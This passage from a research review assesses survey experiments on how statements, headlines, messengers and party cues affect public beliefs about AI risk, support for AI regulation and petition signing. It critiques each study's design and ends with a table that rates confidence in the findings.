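| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (45% with no statement) | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

Demand for intervention moved in the expected directions, but support for specific policies did not. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps reading anything about AI makes people select more of the policies offered.

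Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI discourages people from acting on it. That conclusion is too broad, because the pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign. It also relies on what people said they would do. Almost 43 percent of the sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed when the link appeared at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether any statement changed what people did.

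### Movement against prior beliefs

Before reading the statements, respondents described in their own words how automation and AI would affect jobs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The other two statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. The statements therefore narrowed the differences between people. The reactions of left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ significantly.

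This result is some evidence against identity-protective cognition, but clearer evidence against ordinary confirmation bias. If pessimism about AI had been part of people's identity, pessimists should have been the hardest to reassure, but they weren't. However, the politician had no party, so rejecting the statement wouldn't have shown loyalty to anyone. Pessimists who already wanted intervention also couldn't express stronger support for it on a yes-or-no question, which left them little room to move except towards the other side.

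Identity may matter more when AI enters a dispute that already divides people. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) ran three experiments in which 804 people read about AI systems that had detected possible bias. In one story a loan manager rejected same-sex couples unusually often, and in another a judge ruled against polluters unusually often. Regardless of their general attitude to AI, people trusted the AI more and were more eager to investigate when its finding suited their politics. Some of them may simply have disagreed about what counts as wrongdoing.

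A few groups in Battiston's survey became more divided in their choice of petition after reading a statement. They included people over 65, people who disliked technology and people in highly exposed occupations. Workers in exposed occupations might hold on to their views more firmly because they have more to lose. However, some differences will appear by chance when researchers compare many groups, and none of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job.

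The effects didn't last. When 2,991 of the respondents answered again about two months later, demand for intervention no longer differed between the groups. A follow-up of that size could have missed an effect of three or four points, but it would probably have detected the original effect of 6.7 points.

### Warnings of extinction

Some critics, including the journal *Nature* in a 2023 editorial, object that talk of extinction makes people forget the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none.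 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of predictions they tested. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

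These ratings don't fully resolve the critics' concern, because a person can rate every danger as serious. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a focus on extinction could still reduce the attention they give to discrimination. The clearest result also comes from a question about whether AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which mixes beliefs about danger with beliefs about capability.

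People may change their minds more after reading a longer warning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, participants took a darker view of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times as probable if the packet had changed their views as if it hadn't, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the result on whether humans would lose control of AI was inconclusive.

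The change in views of society is more reliable than the change in views of safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society both times. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, which may itself have led to gloomier answers. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected.

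The largest reported shift comes from the study with the weakest design, in which 89 people completed surveys before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk and a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a rise from 50 to 70 percent in their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Of the people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

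Unbiased learners would behave like this, since people who know the least have the most to learn from an evening's discussion. But newcomers might also defer to a room full of alarmed people. The audience, whose median estimate was already 50 percent, was very different from the general public, and there was no comparison group.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading scientists and company heads. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of the roughly 340 people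 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | Under 1% |

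The most common objection was to the comparison with other problems, and people can object to it while still believing that AI is dangerous. Younger people raised this objection more often than older people (43 percent versus 28 percent), and many people named climate change as a bigger problem. Others rejected the idea of extinction but worried about lesser harms. Dolores, the insurance clerk, would probably reject the statement too, yet she wants strict regulation. Campaigners who treat everyone who rejects the statement as an opponent would overlook potential supporters.

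The 22 percent who said "not yet" gave a reason that depends on how capable AI was in 2023, so news of rogue agents in 2026 should have weakened that reason. Their answers also suggest testing a message about how quickly AI's abilities have grown since 2023.

This list does not rule out the influence of money or party, because people who reason towards a conclusion they want, as Kunda describes, might give the same reasons.

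### Which dangers people find compelling

Campaigners who want the public to demand regulation need to decide which dangers to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. In its simplest form, a message's score under this method is:

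score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times, it would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500 = 0.2.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about extinction ranked last overall. Extinction was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The experiment didn't test these explanations, and people may have disliked the extinction messages because they didn't believe them.

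The method can only rank messages against one another. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out at zero even if all 18 messages are persuasive, or none is. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether reading about jobs changed anyone's mind. The focus groups gave reason to doubt that it did, because participants cared about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the threat with political action. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, though they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last.

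Political pollsters have tested messages by measuring support for a candidate, which is a more useful outcome. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports how much that support rose when people read various messages.

| Message | Rise in support |
| --- | --- |
| People, not machines, should make important decisions | 1.9 points |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 points |
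| Pay artists whose work AI companies copy | 1.3 points |
| Protect children from AI companions | 1.3 points |
| Stop data centers raising bills and pollution, and stand up to Trump and his billionaire donors | 0.6 points |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 points |

The results suggest that the danger people say concerns them most isn't always the one that persuades them. When respondents compared worries about data centers, they chose higher utility bills most often, yet the message about bills was among the least persuasive. That message also attacked Trump, which may have put some readers off, so the argument about bills may not be the only reason it did poorly. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on rankings like Trippenbach's.

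A second report, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), combines experiments on over a thousand political videos. Those with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In its example, the speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, but also promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing. Viewers may have responded more to the promises than to the warning. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the report is a "Democratic Party messaging document". That is a good reason to check what the pollsters chose to test and publish, though random assignment can still show which videos won more support. None of these results shows whether viewers became more afraid of AI.

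### After the rise in concern in autumn 2026

Trippenbach's ranking dates from eleven months before rogue AI agents and calls for a slowdown dominated the news. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to dangers they can easily picture. If so, recent examples of AI acting on its own should have made warnings of extinction more compelling. The September 2026 polls, in which most Americans were concerned about human survival, are consistent with that.

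However, widespread concern doesn't guarantee that a message will do well. In various polls in 2025, about 60 percent of people were already concerned about losing control of AI, and extinction still came last in the test. Fear for jobs has also grown, and in September more people feared humans misusing AI than AI acting alone. Jobs and children may therefore still come first, but it is no longer safe to assume that extinction comes last. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test since September. Showing the same 18 messages to a new sample would cost little, and a version with a control group and a follow-up would be much more informative.

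### Wording and messengers

Many critics of AI coverage object to language that makes software sound human, because they think it exaggerates what AI can do. Hou and colleagues tested this on 718 people by editing articles about chatbots and recommendation systems. One version of a sentence said that nobody understands how AI models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. When the results for both technologies were combined, the wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes, including views on job replacement, loss of control and safety testing. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Years of daily exposure to such language might still affect readers' beliefs.

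What a text says matters far more. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI's effect on the environment or no text. The text was positive or negative and came from a scientist or a news outlet reporting on scientists' work. Participants gave all their answers on scales from −100 to 100.

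| Change compared with no text | Positive text | Negative text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | No clear change | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Intention to use AI in future | No clear change | −9.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs roughly five times as much as it changed support for regulation, which fits the pattern in climate research. Participants also became more pessimistic about humanity after reading only about energy and emissions, so a warning about one harm can make people more worried about others.

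The message had almost the same effect whether a scientist or a news outlet delivered it. This is the best evidence on how much the messenger matters in AI communication, but it doesn't test Kahan's idea that people trust speakers who share their values, because neither source clearly belonged to a political side and both relied on scientists.

The Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI, showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by five prominent people. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the survey, whose design resembles a test of whether the messenger matters.

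| Source of the statement | Main point | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms workers and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
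| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Respondents didn't see the names, so the survey can't show whether people trust the Pope on AI more than they trust Altman. The statements also differ in wording and content. Few people would object to moral judgement, but agreeing with Andreessen requires accepting a good deal about AI. To measure the messenger's effect, researchers would have to show the same statement under different names.

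Some campaigners worry that warnings about AI put people off because they come mainly from white men who work in technology. Surveys by Rethink Priorities give this little support, since women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to favour a pause. Women might be even more alarmed if the warnings came from other women, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Party cues

There is very little evidence on how party cues affect views on AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to learn where Trump or either party stands on AI, then measures their belief that AI is dangerous or their support for regulation. Results on other topics are a poor substitute because the influence of party cues "varies dramatically from context to context" (Tappin and Mckay, 2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*).

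Until recently, researchers had few party cues to test. The parties had no established positions on AI when Jacobson and colleagues studied state legislatures. Even under Trump, 22 percent of both Democrats and Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as he has. A clear cue might strongly affect people who don't yet know where their party stands.

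The nearest randomised test concerns trust in a chatbot rather than fear of AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some participants first read that the model was biased against their party, and this warning made it 28 percent less persuasive to them. Ignoring a biased adviser is sensible, so the result isn't clear evidence of party loyalty.

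In a randomised experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent that the local Democratic or Republican candidate held a certain position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Trump has backed federal limits on state AI laws, but Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who supported such limits, and Republicans in the six states studied closely were more negative. This suggests that Republicans don't automatically adopt the administration's position. But the experiment measured how a policy affects support for a candidate, so it didn't directly test whether party cues change support for a policy.

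*Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 89 percent of Republican voters agreed with Trump's statements that advanced AI needs some safeguards. Every respondent was reacting to Trump's statements, so the survey can't show whether he moved Republicans towards caution or how many would have agreed with the same idea from someone else.

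Trump has both dismissed warnings of extinction and called for safeguards, so researchers could truthfully cite him on either side, as Barber and Pope did with other policies. His call for safeguards might be especially influential among Republicans. In an experiment on immigration, an actor read speeches by Obama and Trump so that researchers could separate the effect of the words from that of the leader. The leader's identity mattered only when members of his own party heard him say something they didn't expect.

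One registered trial, Wang's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), addresses identity directly. Wang planned to ask 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or neither, and then to divide $100 between four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The trial was due to end on 1 November 2026, and Wang has not posted any results.

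The trial can show whether identity changes which consequences people think deserve money or new policies, but not whether it changes what they believe about AI, because participants report their expectations before they reflect on their group. With 800 people, it could reliably detect a difference between opposing groups' reactions only if the difference were about half a standard deviation or more, far larger than most effects of messages. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against smaller effects.

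### Effects on belief, policy support and action

The next table rates confidence by the size of the experiment, whether researchers randomised the message, and whether other results agree. All the effects are immediate except those from the two-month follow-up in Battiston's survey.

| Approach | Outcome measured | Effect | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Belief** | | | |
| Headlines about extinction | AI could cause catastrophe | Up about 0.25 points on a five-point scale | Fairly high |
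| Headlines about extinction | Concern about immediate harms | No consistent change | Moderate |
| Long packet of warnings | AI's effect on society | More negative | Low: 97 people, no control group |
| Public event on extinction | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | Median up from 50% to 70% | Very low: self-selected audience |
| Text on AI's environmental costs | AI's effect on the environment | Down 29 points on a 200-point scale | High |
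| Human-like wording | Several beliefs about AI | Little or none | Moderate |
| Scientist instead of news outlet | AI's effect on the environment | No clear difference | Moderate |
| **Policy support** | | | |
| Pessimistic political statement | Demand for intervention | Up 6.7 points, gone after two months | High at first, moderate for the fading |
| Optimistic political statement | Demand for intervention | Down 2.6 points | Moderate |
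| Text on AI's environmental costs | Stricter environmental rules | Up 5 points on a 200-point scale | Moderate |
| Party cue | Support for AI regulation | Unknown | No direct test |
| **Intention and action** | | | |
| Jobs or children instead of extinction | Which message people find most compelling | Jobs first, then children | Moderate for 2025, low for late 2026 |
| Human oversight or protection from fraud | Support for a candidate | Up 1.7 to 1.9 points | Low: partisan pollster, little detail |
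| Optimistic or balanced political statement | Willingness to sign a petition | Down 3 to 3.5 points | Moderate |
| Any political statement | Signing a petition | Unknown: about 3% signed overall | No usable test |
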